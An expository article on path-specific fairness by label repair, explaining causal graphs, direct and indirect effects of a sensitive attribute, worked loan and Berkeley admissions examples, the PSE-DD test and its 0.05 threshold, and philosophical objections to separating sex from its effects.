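# Path-specific fairness by label repair: removing impermissible causal effects of a sensitive attribute from training data

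## Causal graphs, causal paths and repairing data before training

Path-specific fairness by label repair is a method for removing discrimination from the records used to train a classifier, a program that sorts people into classes such as "grant the loan" and "refuse it". Each record contains a person's sensitive attribute, such as race or sex, other attributes such as income, and the past decision about them, called the label. The method starts from a diagram of what influenced the decisions. It separates the justified influences of the sensitive attribute from the unjustified ones, then changes the labels only as much as needed to make the unjustified influence small.

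A classifier needs such treatment because it learns to reproduce the labels in its training data. Suppose loan officers refused black applicants whom they would have accepted if those applicants had been white. A classifier that repeats those refusals matches the labels better than one that does not, so ordinary training favors it. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, warn that algorithms may even amplify the bias in their data. They also point out that the labels can't serve as the usual standard for judging predictions here. Technical papers call the labels the "ground truth", but these labels are biased, so somebody has to define a new target.

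Deleting a sensitive attribute such as race before training, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, stops the classifier from using it directly, but other attributes carry much of the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists names on résumés and browsing histories among these proxies, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) adds geographic location. Location is the classic proxy in lending. Neighbourhoods differ in their racial make-up, so a lender that uses postcodes can reject black applicants without looking at their race, a practice called redlining.

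Deleting every attribute that correlates with race would also remove income, which a lender has good reason to ask about. Correlation cannot tell the two attributes apart, since both correlate with race and both help to predict the decision. Plečko and Bareinboim make the general point that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish the causal mechanisms behind a disparity, even with unlimited data.

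### The causal graph of a loan decision

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, introduce the method with four variables: race, postcode, income and loan. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. In this example, race has arrows to postcode, income and loan, and postcode and income each have an arrow to loan. A missing arrow is also an assumption. Having no arrow between postcode and income means assuming that neither directly influences the other, which is doubtful in a real city but keeps the example small.

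A causal path is a chain of arrows that all point forward. Three of them lead from race to the loan:

- Race → Loan, the direct path. The bank treats applicants differently because of their race, and this path is impermissible.
- Race → Postcode → Loan. Postcode is a redlining attribute, meaning an apparently neutral attribute whose use in the decision nobody can justify, so this path is impermissible too.
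- Race → Income → Loan. If the bank may consider income, this path is permissible, even though it produces a racial gap in lending wherever incomes differ by race.

Not every connection in the graph is a causal path. Postcode and loan are also linked by Postcode ← Race → Loan, but the first arrow on that route points backwards. This link would make postcode and loan correlate even if the bank ignored postcodes.

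Each variable has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows into it. If all four variables have two values, the table for the loan has eight rows, one for each combination of race, postcode and income. The tables for postcode and income have two rows each. Race has no parents, so its table holds only the shares of the two groups in the population.

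Multiplied together, the tables give the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every possible kind of record. With S for race, R for postcode, I for income and Y for the loan, the factorisation is

P(s, r, i, y) = P(s) · P(r | s) · P(i | s) · P(y | s, r, i).

The same rule holds for any causal graph, with one factor per variable. It depends on the Markov condition, under which no variable outside a given variable's descendants carries further information about it once the values of its parents are known. The condition holds if the unrecorded causes of different variables are independent.

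Each factor describes a separate mechanism. P(r | s) describes where people of each group live, P(i | s) what they earn, and P(y | s, r, i) how the bank decides. We can therefore replace one factor without changing the others. An intervention replaces the factor for the sensitive attribute, and label repair replaces the factor for the decision.

All of this assumes that the graph is correct. Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm to infer it from the data, with some constraints on which attributes come earlier in time, while Plečko and Bareinboim want domain experts, social scientists and policymakers to supply the causal knowledge.

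### Intervention and total effect

An intervention sets a variable to a value by force, whatever its causes would otherwise have made it. The notation is do(S = s), or do(s) for short. To compute the result, one strikes the variable's own table from the factorisation and writes the forced value wherever the variable appears in the other tables. For the loan this gives

P(y | do(s)) = Σ P(r | s) · P(i | s) · P(y | s, r, i),

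where the sum runs over all combinations of postcode and income.

Forcing a variable to take a value can give a very different answer from observing that value. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, construct a hiring example in which the attribute of concern is a criminal conviction. Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men but only 1% of the women have a conviction. The employer hires 6% of the men with a conviction and 20% of those without, and 1% of the women with a conviction and 5% of those without. The observed hiring rates hardly differ, at 5.95% for applicants with a conviction and 5.15% for those without. If convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% for applicants with a conviction and 12.5% for those without. The observed rates hide this strong preference for people with a clean record because nearly everyone with a conviction is a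 man, and the employer also prefers men.

In the loan graph, no arrow points into race, so no common cause can distort the comparison, and P(y | do(s)) equals the conditional probability P(y | s). Zhang and colleagues assume the same of sensitive attributes in general, reasoning that such attributes are inherent in a person. Their later journal article shows how to adjust the calculation when this assumption fails.

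The total effect is the difference that an intervention on the sensitive attribute makes to the probability of a favourable decision. With s+ for the advantaged group, s− for the disadvantaged group and y+ for a granted loan,

TE(s+, s−) = P(y+ | do(s+)) − P(y+ | do(s−)).

Since race has no parents in the graph, the total effect is the gap between the approval rates of the two groups, which the older literature on discrimination calls the risk difference. It combines the effects of the bank's treatment of race, its use of postcodes and its use of incomes, so a total effect of ten percentage points might be entirely unjustified or entirely due to income.

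### Path-specific effects

It seems easy to isolate the direct path by holding postcode and income constant and changing race alone. The same method does not work for the indirect paths, because the direct arrow has no variable on it that could be held constant to block it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) solved this problem by switching paths on and off, whereas earlier work had fixed variables. Each variable responds to the change through the arrows on the chosen paths, while every other arrow carries the value it would have carried if nothing had changed.

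The idea also has uses outside discrimination. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, apply it to AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines may also affect survival. A doctor can ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. This effect is neither the direct effect of AZT nor its whole indirect effect.

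Write π for the chosen set of paths. The path-specific effect is

SE_π(s+, s−) = P(y+ | do(s+ along π, s− along all other paths)) − P(y+ | do(s−)).

The second term is the baseline, in which everybody belongs to the disadvantaged group in every respect. In the first term, the change to the advantaged group passes only along the paths in π. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) still uses essentially this definition and treats the direct effect as the case of a path with a single arrow.

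In the loan example, the effect along the direct path is the expected change in approvals for black applicants if the bank treated them as white but their postcodes and incomes stayed the same. The effect along the path through postcode is the expected change if they lived where white applicants live, but the bank still saw them as black and their incomes stayed the same. Both situations are hypothetical. The first resembles an instruction that a bank could follow, but the second would require a change in where people live.

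### Where the repair takes place

Zhang, Wu and Wu of the University of Arkansas posted the method as a preprint in November 2016, presented it at the AI conference IJCAI in 2017 and extended it in a journal article, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*. They measure one effect along the direct path and another along all paths through redlining attributes. If either exceeds a threshold τ, they replace the decision's probability table with a nearby one that brings both effects to τ or below, then generate new training data from the altered joint distribution. They usually set τ at 0.05, or five percentage points, a figure they take from British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. Because the repair works on probabilities, it does not identify which individual applicants the bank wronged.

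Repairing data before training is a form of pre-processing, one of three stages at which a developer can enforce fairness. *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, 2022) compares the three. Pre-processing lets any type of classifier learn from the repaired data, but because the repair happens before there are any predictions, it does not always come with a provable guarantee about them. In-processing builds fairness into the training procedure, usually as a constraint on what the classifier optimises. This gives more direct control but requires rewriting the learning algorithm for each type of model. Post-processing changes only the trained classifier's outputs, which avoids retraining but, in the paper's experiments, left less room for balancing fairness against accuracy.

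Pre-processing methods differ in what they change. Kamiran and Calders resample the rows of the data until the sensitive attribute and the label are statistically independent. Salimi and colleagues insert and delete rows. Feldman and colleagues alter the attributes, shifting each one's values until its distribution looks the same in both groups, and Calmon and colleagues alter attributes and labels together. A technique called massaging, which predates 2016, changes only labels, flipping those of selected people. Zhang and colleagues added a causal account of how much of the gap the new labels should remove.

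Because label repair leaves the attributes alone, the resulting classifier can be used on new applicants without altering their data. A classifier trained on altered attributes may misjudge applicants with real postcodes and incomes unless their data are altered in the same way. The versions of Feldman's and Calmon's methods that Islam and colleagues tested do alter the test data as well as the training data. Zhang and colleagues also argue that changing the table of the decision should affect the classifier, because the table contains the relation between the decision and the other attributes, which is exactly what the classifier learns. The repair changes how decisions respond to inequalities in housing and income, but not the inequalities themselves.

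Causal pre-processing remains an active line of research, and some of it now tries to do without a ready-made graph, as *CausalPre* (2025) does.

### Two readings of path-specific fairness

Zhang and colleagues designed the method to limit the sensitive attribute's effect on the labels along chosen causal paths. They constrain the direct effect and the effect through redlining attributes, each only down to the threshold, and deliberately leave the effect through income in place. Islam and colleagues instead describe the method as changing the labels to remove all causal influence of the sensitive attribute, direct or indirect. Their appendix adds that the method can measure influence along specific paths "if desired", which makes the choice of paths seem optional.

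In the loan example, race has no parents in the graph, so removing its total effect means closing the gap in approval rates. Black and white applicants would have to receive loans at the same rate even if their incomes differ. This requirement is demographic parity, which can be defined without a causal graph. The original reading, by contrast, allows a gap as large as the difference in incomes explains.

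Other accounts agree with the original. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) describes a repair that brings path-specific effects under τ, and *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) describes path-specific fairness as letting institutions decide which paths are admissible. Path-specific fairness has that meaning below. The broader reading is then the special case in which no path is permissible. Zhang and colleagues prove in the journal article that if π contains every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the decision, the path-specific effect equals the total effect.

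On either reading, the method needs two assumptions. The first is that the impermissible effects are identifiable, meaning that they can be computed from the recorded data and the causal graph alone. This can fail when a chosen and an unchosen path run through the same variable, called a recanting witness. The second is that a classifier's predictions follow the labels it learned from. Nabi and Shpitser doubted this from the start, and it failed in experiments in *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017), where repairing the training data left discrimination in the predictions unless the researchers also adjusted the classifier.

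## A loan decision: measuring the effect that travels along each path

This example uses invented numbers for the loan graph to show how much of an approval gap each causal path produces. Suppose half the applicants are white (s+) and half are black (s−). The probability of having a good postcode is 0.8 for white applicants and 0.3 for black applicants. The probability of having a high income is 0.6 for white applicants and 0.4 for black applicants. Within each group, postcode and income are independent. The bank starts with an approval probability of 0.1 and adds 0.1 if the applicant is white, 0.2 for a good postcode and 0.4 for a high income.

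| Postcode, income | Share of white applicants | Share of black applicants | Approval if white | Approval if black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, low | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Good, low | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Bad, high | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Good, high | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Each group's approval rate is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by the matching approval probability. The rate is 0.016 + 0.128 + 0.072 + 0.384 = 0.60 for white applicants and 0.042 + 0.054 + 0.140 + 0.084 = 0.32 for black applicants, a gap of 28 percentage points.

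### Splitting the gap

The direct effect is how much the approval rate would change if black applicants kept their postcodes and incomes but the bank applied its probabilities for white applicants. Multiplying the second column of shares by the first column of approvals, row by row, and adding the results gives 0.42 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.4 + 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.42. Black applicants' actual rate is 0.32, so the direct effect is 0.10.

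For the path through postcode, the bank still treats the applicants as black and their incomes stay the same, but 80% of them now have a good postcode. Their approval rate becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.42, so this effect is also 0.10. For the path through income, 60% have a high income and everything else, including postcode, stays as it was originally. The approval rate becomes 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.40, so the effect is 0.08.

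The three effects add up to the gap of 0.28. The two impermissible paths account for 0.20 of it. The other 0.08 runs through income, which the bank is allowed to use, so a gap of that size could remain after a complete repair.

The direct effect and the effect through postcode are both ten percentage points, but they differ in who gains. Every black applicant would gain ten points if the bank treated them as white, whatever their postcode and income. The effect through postcode is an average over unequal gains. The share of black applicants with a good postcode would rise from 0.3 to 0.8, so on balance half of them would move to a good one and gain 20 points each, while the others would gain nothing. Income works the same way, with a fifth of the applicants gaining 40 points each.

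Pearl connects the indirect effect with a policy of concealment. If employers may not ask about an applicant's sex and cannot infer it from anything else, any difference that remains in hiring comes from the indirect paths. If the bank could not see race and treated everybody as it now treats black applicants, white applicants would have an approval rate of 0.50. A gap of 0.18 would remain, of which only 0.08 comes from income.

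### The general formulas

Real records have more attributes than postcode and income, and some of these influence one another. Let Q stand for all the parents of the decision Y other than S, and q for one combination of their values. In the loan example, q is a row of the table. Zhang and colleagues prove in the journal article that the direct effect is

SE_d(s+, s−) = Σ P(y+ | s+, q) · P(q | s−) − P(y+ | s−),

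where the sum runs over all combinations q. The first factor is the approval probability of a white applicant with attributes q. The second is the share of black applicants who have those attributes. Their product, added up, is the rate at which the bank would approve black applicants if it treated them as white, and the last term is the rate at which it does approve them.

Every term in this formula can be computed from the records, and under the assumptions below, the structure of the causal graph never prevents this. An effect cannot be computed when some variable would have to take one value for the chosen paths and another for the rest. The direct path has no variable between its ends, so every attribute keeps its value under s−.

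The direct effect is hard to estimate precisely when few applicants share the same attributes. The 1,000 applicants in the loan example include 210 black applicants with a bad postcode and a low income, but only 40 white ones. The approval rate of those 40 people has a weight of 0.42 in the direct effect, and the estimate of that effect has a standard error of about four percentage points. The number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added, and ten attributes with two values each already make 1,024. Zhang and colleagues reduced every attribute in one of their datasets to two values partly because the data were too sparse.

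The formula for the indirect effect needs a further step, because only some of the attributes should respond to the change of race. Take the children of S other than Y, that is, the attributes with an arrow from the sensitive attribute. Put those that begin an impermissible path into a set A and the others into a set B. All remaining variables except S and Y, which have no arrow from S, form a set C. Then

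SE_i(s+, s−) = Σ P(y+ | s−, q) · Π_A P(a | s+, pa) · Π_B P(b | s−, pa) · Π_C P(c | pa) − P(y+ | s−).

Here pa stands for the values of a variable's parents other than S, Π_A is the product over all variables in A, and the sum runs over all combinations of values of the variables in A, B and C.

- P(y+ | s−, q) is the bank's decision rule for black applicants, since the direct arrow still carries s−.
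- The factors for A describe how the redlining attributes, and any attributes that lead to them, would be distributed if the applicants were white.
- The factors for B keep attributes such as income as they are among black applicants.
- The factors for C do not mention race. These variables change only if their own parents change.

In the loan example, A contains postcode, B contains income and C is empty, so the sum is the approval rate of 0.42 found above. Suppose the bank also considers the value of the applicant's home, which depends on race only through postcode. Home value then belongs in C. Its table stays the same, but black applicants have more valuable homes in the calculation because they have better postcodes there.

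If every indirect path is impermissible, no member of B affects the result, and the formula simplifies to Σ P(y+ | s−, q) · P(q | s+) − P(y+ | s−). This is the direct formula with the two groups swapped inside the sum. For the bank, it gives 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18, the combined effect of postcode and income.

The division into A and B fails if an attribute begins both an impermissible and a permissible path. That attribute would belong in both sets, and then the data do not determine the indirect effect.

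### What the formulas assume

Zhang and colleagues derive the formulas assuming that the sensitive attribute has no causes in the graph, the decision has no effects in it, and the unrecorded causes are independent of one another.

The total effect equals the difference in approval rates because of the first assumption. Conditioning on an applicant being black divides the joint distribution by P(s−). If S has no parents, its factor in that distribution is P(s−), so the division removes the same factor that an intervention would remove. If S has a cause Z, its factor is P(s− | z), which the division does not cancel, and the remaining ratio gives extra weight to the values of Z that are common in the group.

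Plečko and Bareinboim write the plain difference as the total effect, which is causal, plus a spurious part, which comes from common causes. In Nabi and Shpitser's hiring example, sex influenced both criminal convictions and hiring. The total effect of a conviction was −9 percentage points and the spurious part was +9.8, so the plain difference was only 0.8 points in favour of applicants with a conviction.

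Back-door adjustment removes the spurious part. It needs a set of recorded variables Z that S does not influence and that block every route between S and Y beginning with an arrow into S. One makes the comparison separately for each value of Z and then averages the results with the weights P(z), the same for both groups. In the hiring example Z is sex, and since half the applicants are men, the adjusted rate with a conviction is 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 1% = 3.5%. For the direct effect, the adjusted formula of Zhang and colleagues is

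SE_d(s+, s−) = Σ P(y+ | s+, q, z) · P(q | s−, z) · P(z) − Σ P(y+ | s−, z) · P(z),

where the first sum runs over q and z and the second over z alone. With nothing to adjust for, it turns back into the earlier formula. They adjust the indirect effect in the same way.

The adjustment also allows the decision to have effects. For example, a refused applicant may have more expensive debts a year later. Those debts are a consequence of the decision, and therefore of race, so they cannot be in Z. They cannot be in Q either, because Q contains only causes of the decision.

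It does not help with the assumption about unrecorded causes. Suppose wealthy parents both raise an applicant's income and act as guarantors for the loan, but the records contain no information about parents. Applicants with high incomes would then have higher approval rates partly because of their guarantors. The table for the decision would overstate the effect of income itself, and we couldn't correct the error using any recorded variable.

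An attribute missing from the records also changes what "direct" means. The direct arrow stands for every influence of race that does not pass through another variable in the graph. If the bank used income but the records left it out, the direct formula would give 0.18, because it would include the effect through income. Direct effects from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) examines why women in the Adult dataset, a set of American census records, are more likely than men to have a low income. It attributes about 16 percentage points of the 19-point gap to the direct effect of sex. For the same dataset, Zhang and colleagues compute a direct effect of 2.5 points. One likely reason is that the two graphs place different variables between sex and income.

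Two other restrictions are only for convenience. For a numerical decision, such as the amount of a loan, expected values replace probabilities. With more than two racial groups, one compares each other group with the disadvantaged group.

### Why the effects need not add up

The three effects in the loan example add up because each attribute adds a fixed amount to the approval probability, regardless of the others. Now suppose a good postcode adds 0.3 for white applicants but still 0.2 for black applicants. The approval rate of white applicants then rises from 0.60 to 0.68, and the gap between the two groups widens from 0.28 to 0.36.

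The direct effect rises to 0.13, because treating a black applicant as white now adds 0.1 in a bad postcode and 0.2 in a good one, and 30% of black applicants have a good postcode. The effects through postcode and income remain 0.10 and 0.08, since both calculations use the bank's rule for black applicants, which has not changed. The sum is 0.31, which is 0.05 short of the gap. The missing 0.05 comes from the extra 0.1 for the additional 50% of black applicants who would have a good postcode if they were white. It arises only when race changes along both the direct path and the path through postcode.

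The size of the direct effect now depends on whose postcodes the calculation uses. Pearl distinguishes the controlled direct effect, which holds the other variables at chosen values, from the natural direct effect, which leaves them at the values people would have had anyway. The controlled effect is 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the postcode. The natural effect is 0.13 with black applicants' postcodes, but treating white applicants as black would lower their outcome by 0.18, because more of them live where the controlled effect is 0.2.

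*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* still decomposes the total effect exactly, as the direct effect minus the indirect effect in the reverse direction. For the bank, the reverse effect is the change in white applicants' approval rate if they had black applicants' postcodes and incomes but the bank still treated them as white. The rate would fall from 0.68 to 0.45, an effect of −0.23, so the total effect is 0.13 − (−0.23) = 0.36. This decomposition assigns the missing 0.05 to the indirect effect. Starting from the other group would assign it to the direct effect, and the data give no reason to prefer either starting group.

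A published breakdown by path may add up only because of the method used. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) analyses mortgage applications in New York State in 2022, where the racial gap in denial rates was 7.94 percentage points. It estimates a direct effect of 1.86 points and an indirect effect of 6.09 points through financial attributes. Of the indirect effect, it assigns 2.4 points to the debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 to the credit score, 1.4 to income and 0.7 to the size of the loan relative to the home's value. These shares add up because the paper estimates each path by multiplying two regression coefficients and then divides the indirect effect in proportion to the results. They are useful for ranking the paths, but they do not measure what would happen if race changed along one path only.

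### The test for discrimination

Zhang and colleagues turn the formulas into a discovery algorithm, PSE-DD. Its inputs are the records, a list of redlining attributes and the threshold τ. It runs as follows:

1. Infer the causal graph from the records.
2. Compute the direct effect, and report direct discrimination if it is greater than τ.
3. Sort the children of the sensitive attribute into the sets A and B.
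4. If some attribute belongs to both sets, report the indirect effect as unknown.
5. Otherwise compute the indirect effect, and report indirect discrimination if it is greater than τ.

The algorithm repeats each comparison with the groups swapped to also detect discrimination against the group that usually has the advantage. In the original loan example, both impermissible effects are 0.10, which exceeds τ = 0.05, so the algorithm reports direct and indirect discrimination against black applicants. With the groups swapped, both effects are −0.10, and it reports no discrimination against white applicants.

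Listing every path in a large graph could take exponentially long, so the sorting step checks only which nodes can be reached from which others. A child of S belongs in A if it is, or leads to, a redlining attribute that leads to the decision. It belongs in B if it has a route to the decision that avoids all redlining attributes, or no route at all. The routine printed in the journal article omits the check for B and instead puts a child in B whenever it fails the check for A with respect to at least one redlining attribute. With a single redlining attribute, no child can be in both sets, so the routine would never report an unknown effect. With two, it can report an unknown effect where none exists. Implementations should follow the article's definition of the sets instead.

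Testing the direct and indirect effects separately can also miss their joint effect. Suppose that race and postcode matter to the bank only in combination, with a bonus of 0.15 for white applicants in good postcodes. The direct effect is 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, which is below the threshold τ. The effect through postcode is zero, because a good postcode does nothing for somebody whom the bank treats as black. Exchanging the groups makes both effects negative, so the data pass every test. Yet if race changed along both impermissible paths together, the approval rate of black applicants would rise by 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12. Comparing this joint effect with τ as well would detect the problem.

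### Where the figure of 0.05 comes from

Zhang and colleagues let the user choose τ to suit the applicable law. They take 0.05 from British law, but the *Sex Discrimination Act 1975* gives no such number in its definition of discrimination. Under the Act, a requirement that applied equally to both sexes could be discriminatory if women complied at a "considerably smaller" rate than men, and the Act left tribunals and courts to decide what that meant.

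The Independent's *New roster created discrimination on sex ground* (1998) summarises a 1998 Court of Appeal case about a difference of almost exactly five percentage points. London Underground had introduced a new shift system for its train operators, which all 2,023 men but only 20 of the 21 women (95.2%) could work. The court upheld the finding of indirect discrimination. It allowed the tribunal to consider how few women there were, since one more woman unable to comply would have raised the share of women who could not to about 10%, while one man would hardly have changed the figure for men. A difference of 4.8 points was therefore enough in that case, although PSE-DD would not flag it.

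The Act also compares how many people can meet a requirement, whereas τ limits a path-specific effect, which is a change in the probability of a favourable decision. Five points is best understood as a convention borrowed from discussions of group differences. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, report that British law refers to differences between rates, while American law mainly uses their ratio. Under the American four-fifths rule for hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the other group's rate is initial evidence of indirect discrimination, which the employer can rebut.

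For the bank in the original example, a difference and a ratio lead to the same conclusion, since 0.32 is only 53% of 0.60. The choice between them matters when approvals are rare. A lender that approved 4% of white applicants and 1% of black applicants, purely because of their race, would have a direct effect of 0.03. The lender would pass the test at τ = 0.05, even though white applicants were four times as likely to get a loan.

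## University admissions: which paths are permissible

Postcode and income were easy to classify in the loan example, but department choice in university admissions is harder. The best-known data on it come from the University of California, Berkeley, whose 1973 graduate admissions Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell analysed in *Science* in 1975. In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied, and Berkeley accepted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*.

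The gap disappears within most departments. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest, which received over a third of all applications.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
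| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men's rate was only three or four percentage points higher in the other two. Yet the six departments together admitted 44.5% of the men and 30.3% of the women. Just over half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted most of their applicants, while 93% of the women applied to the other four, which rejected most of theirs.

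### The verdict with and without the path through department

The causal graph has two paths, Sex → Admission and Sex → Department → Admission. Plečko and Bareinboim are certain that a university may not consider sex itself, but say only that using department choice might be acceptable.

The direct effect is the change in the women's overall admission rate if they applied to the same departments but were admitted to each at the men's rate. Their overall rate would stay at 30.3%, so the direct effect is zero. The effect through department is the change if the women applied to departments in the same proportions as the men but kept their own admission rate in each. Their overall rate would rise to 51.5%, an effect of 21 percentage points.

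With the threshold τ at 0.05, the test therefore finds no discrimination against women if the path through department is permissible. If department is a redlining attribute, the effect in the same records is four times the threshold.

Swapping the groups gives a direct effect above the threshold even when department is permissible. If the men had applied to the same departments but been admitted at the women's rate in each, 51.5% of them would have got in, seven points more than actually did. This effect is against men, and department A accounts for six of the seven points. However, the women's rates in departments A and B come from only 108 and 25 applicants, so the estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the true effect could easily be below the threshold.

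The University of Pennsylvania calculation weights each department by its total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. This four-point difference is below the threshold. It is an average of the zero difference found when departments are weighted by women's choices and the seven-point difference found when they are weighted by men's, so whether the difference exceeds the threshold depends on whose choices are used.

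All these comparisons also leave out how good the applicants were. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) reproduces Pearl's fuller diagram of the case, which includes career objectives and an unrecorded variable for aptitude. If the few women who applied to department A were unusually strong, the department could have admitted 82% of them while still holding them to a higher standard than the men.

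Which paths count as permissible also determines what label repair would do. If department is permissible, the repair brings the admission rates of men and women in department A closer together. If department is a redlining attribute, the repair must make women's chances depend much less on which department they apply to. Suppose it shrinks all the differences between departments in women's admission rates by the same proportion and keeps women's overall rate the same. To reduce the effect to five percentage points, it would have to raise women's rate in department F from 7% to about 25% and lower their rate in department A from 82% to about 42%.

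### Three rules for sorting paths

The strictest rule permits no path at all. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Some accounts add that everything else about the person stays the same. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) states this condition, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) treats it as an implicit assumption. Holding everything else fixed would test only the direct path. Under the formal definition, as set out in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), anything the sensitive attribute influences changes with it. For a woman rejected by department F, the test is whether she would also have been rejected as a man, even though as a man she might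 have applied to department A.

The case for this rule is strong at Berkeley. Society encourages women towards some fields and away from others, and the university decides how many places each field has. If it funds few places in the fields that women choose, women are disadvantaged even if no committee looks at their sex. Accepting department choice as an explanation means accepting both the encouragement and the funding. But under this rule, admissions can hardly take account of department at all. The rule also applies to each individual, whereas the other two, as *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) points out, measure discrimination at the level of groups. Applying it therefore requires a model of which department each woman would have chosen as a man.

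*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus et al., 2017) proposes a more permissive rule. A variable is "resolving" if the sensitive attribute influences it in a way accepted as non-discriminatory. Discrimination remains unresolved if some causal path from the sensitive attribute reaches the decision without passing through a resolving variable. One argument for treating department as resolving is that applicants choose it themselves and a history department can only admit people who apply to study history, so the fair comparison is with others competing for the same places. The rule also requires the institution to justify each influence it wants to keep, and the institution is usually the party that knows why it uses an attribute.

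Zhang, Wu and Wu, by contrast, treat an indirect path as impermissible only if it passes through an attribute on the user's redlining list. Sex influences almost everything about an adult's life at least a little, so banning every unapproved path would make nearly every attribute in the records suspect. The repair would then change decisions for reasons nobody had examined. With a list, each change to the labels follows from an objection to a specific attribute.

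The rules differ most when nobody has classified an attribute. For the six departments they give these verdicts on discrimination against women:

| Rule | Department unclassified | Department accepted | Department rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Discrimination | Discrimination | Discrimination |
| Resolving variables | Discrimination | None | Discrimination |
| Redlining list | None | None | Discrimination |

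The column for an unclassified department matters because real records can have dozens of attributes, and a committee may review only a few. If the committee overlooks an attribute, the redlining list leaves discrimination in the labels, whereas the rule of resolving variables removes influences that may have been justified. Kilbertus and colleagues also define a second criterion, proxy discrimination, which has the same default as the redlining list because it concerns only paths through variables that somebody has named as proxies.

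The rules can also disagree when every attribute has been reviewed. Suppose that sex influences career objectives, which influence the choice of department. A university treats department choice as a resolving variable, but it puts career objectives on the redlining list because it objects to the way schools steer girls' ambitions. The path through objectives and department is then acceptable under the rule of resolving variables, since one resolving variable is enough to block it, but impermissible under the redlining list, where one redlining attribute is enough to rule it out. The university would have to decide whether a free choice of department makes the effect of the earlier steering acceptable.

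### The objection that sex is not separate from its effects

All three rules assume that sex and department choice are distinct. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. A causal graph requires modularity, meaning that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, as the loan calculations assumed. They argue that sex violates modularity because many of its supposed effects are part of what sex is as a social category.

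They use religion as an example. Sunday Mass and belief in papal infallibility help to make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than being effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would no longer have the same meaning or consequences. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Mass" implies that they would stay the same even then. Likewise, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that more men apply to mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men. An intervention that changes those facts also changes the category.

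Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also ask why the direct arrow is a concern. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the special kind of wrong that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social significance. It would be if people with attached earlobes were generally thought unfit for mathematics and steered away from it. The direct path therefore matters morally because of the same facts that the graph represents as separate, indirect paths. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the division into direct and indirect effects has little justification. They do not think that every practice that acts on sex is wrong, since deciding that still requires a moral theory.

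The Berkeley figures show where the objection is strongest. To calculate the direct effect, one compares men's and women's admission rates within each department, given the applicants and attitudes of 1973. This does not require imagining a world in which mathematics is no longer associated with men. The earlobe argument helps explain why a gap within a department would be wrong, but it is not needed to measure the gap.

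The indirect effect is much more vulnerable because it assumes that department A would still admit 82% of its female applicants if 31% of the women applied there instead of 6%. With about 560 female applicants instead of 108, the department would have to admit about 970 people, including the men, but it actually admitted 600. It would run out of places even if the social meaning of sex stayed the same. The additional women might also be less suited to the subject than the 108 who chose it. The 21 points measure the effect of women's existing choices of department at existing admission rates, and they don't predict what would happen if women applied elsewhere.

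### Replies to the objection

Greiner and Rubin (2011) reply by replacing race with the decision-maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change by altering the name on an application. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects that this works only for the direct path. An employer's perception of a candidate cannot explain the qualifications the candidate already has. Similarly, a Berkeley department's perception of an applicant as a woman cannot explain why she applied there.

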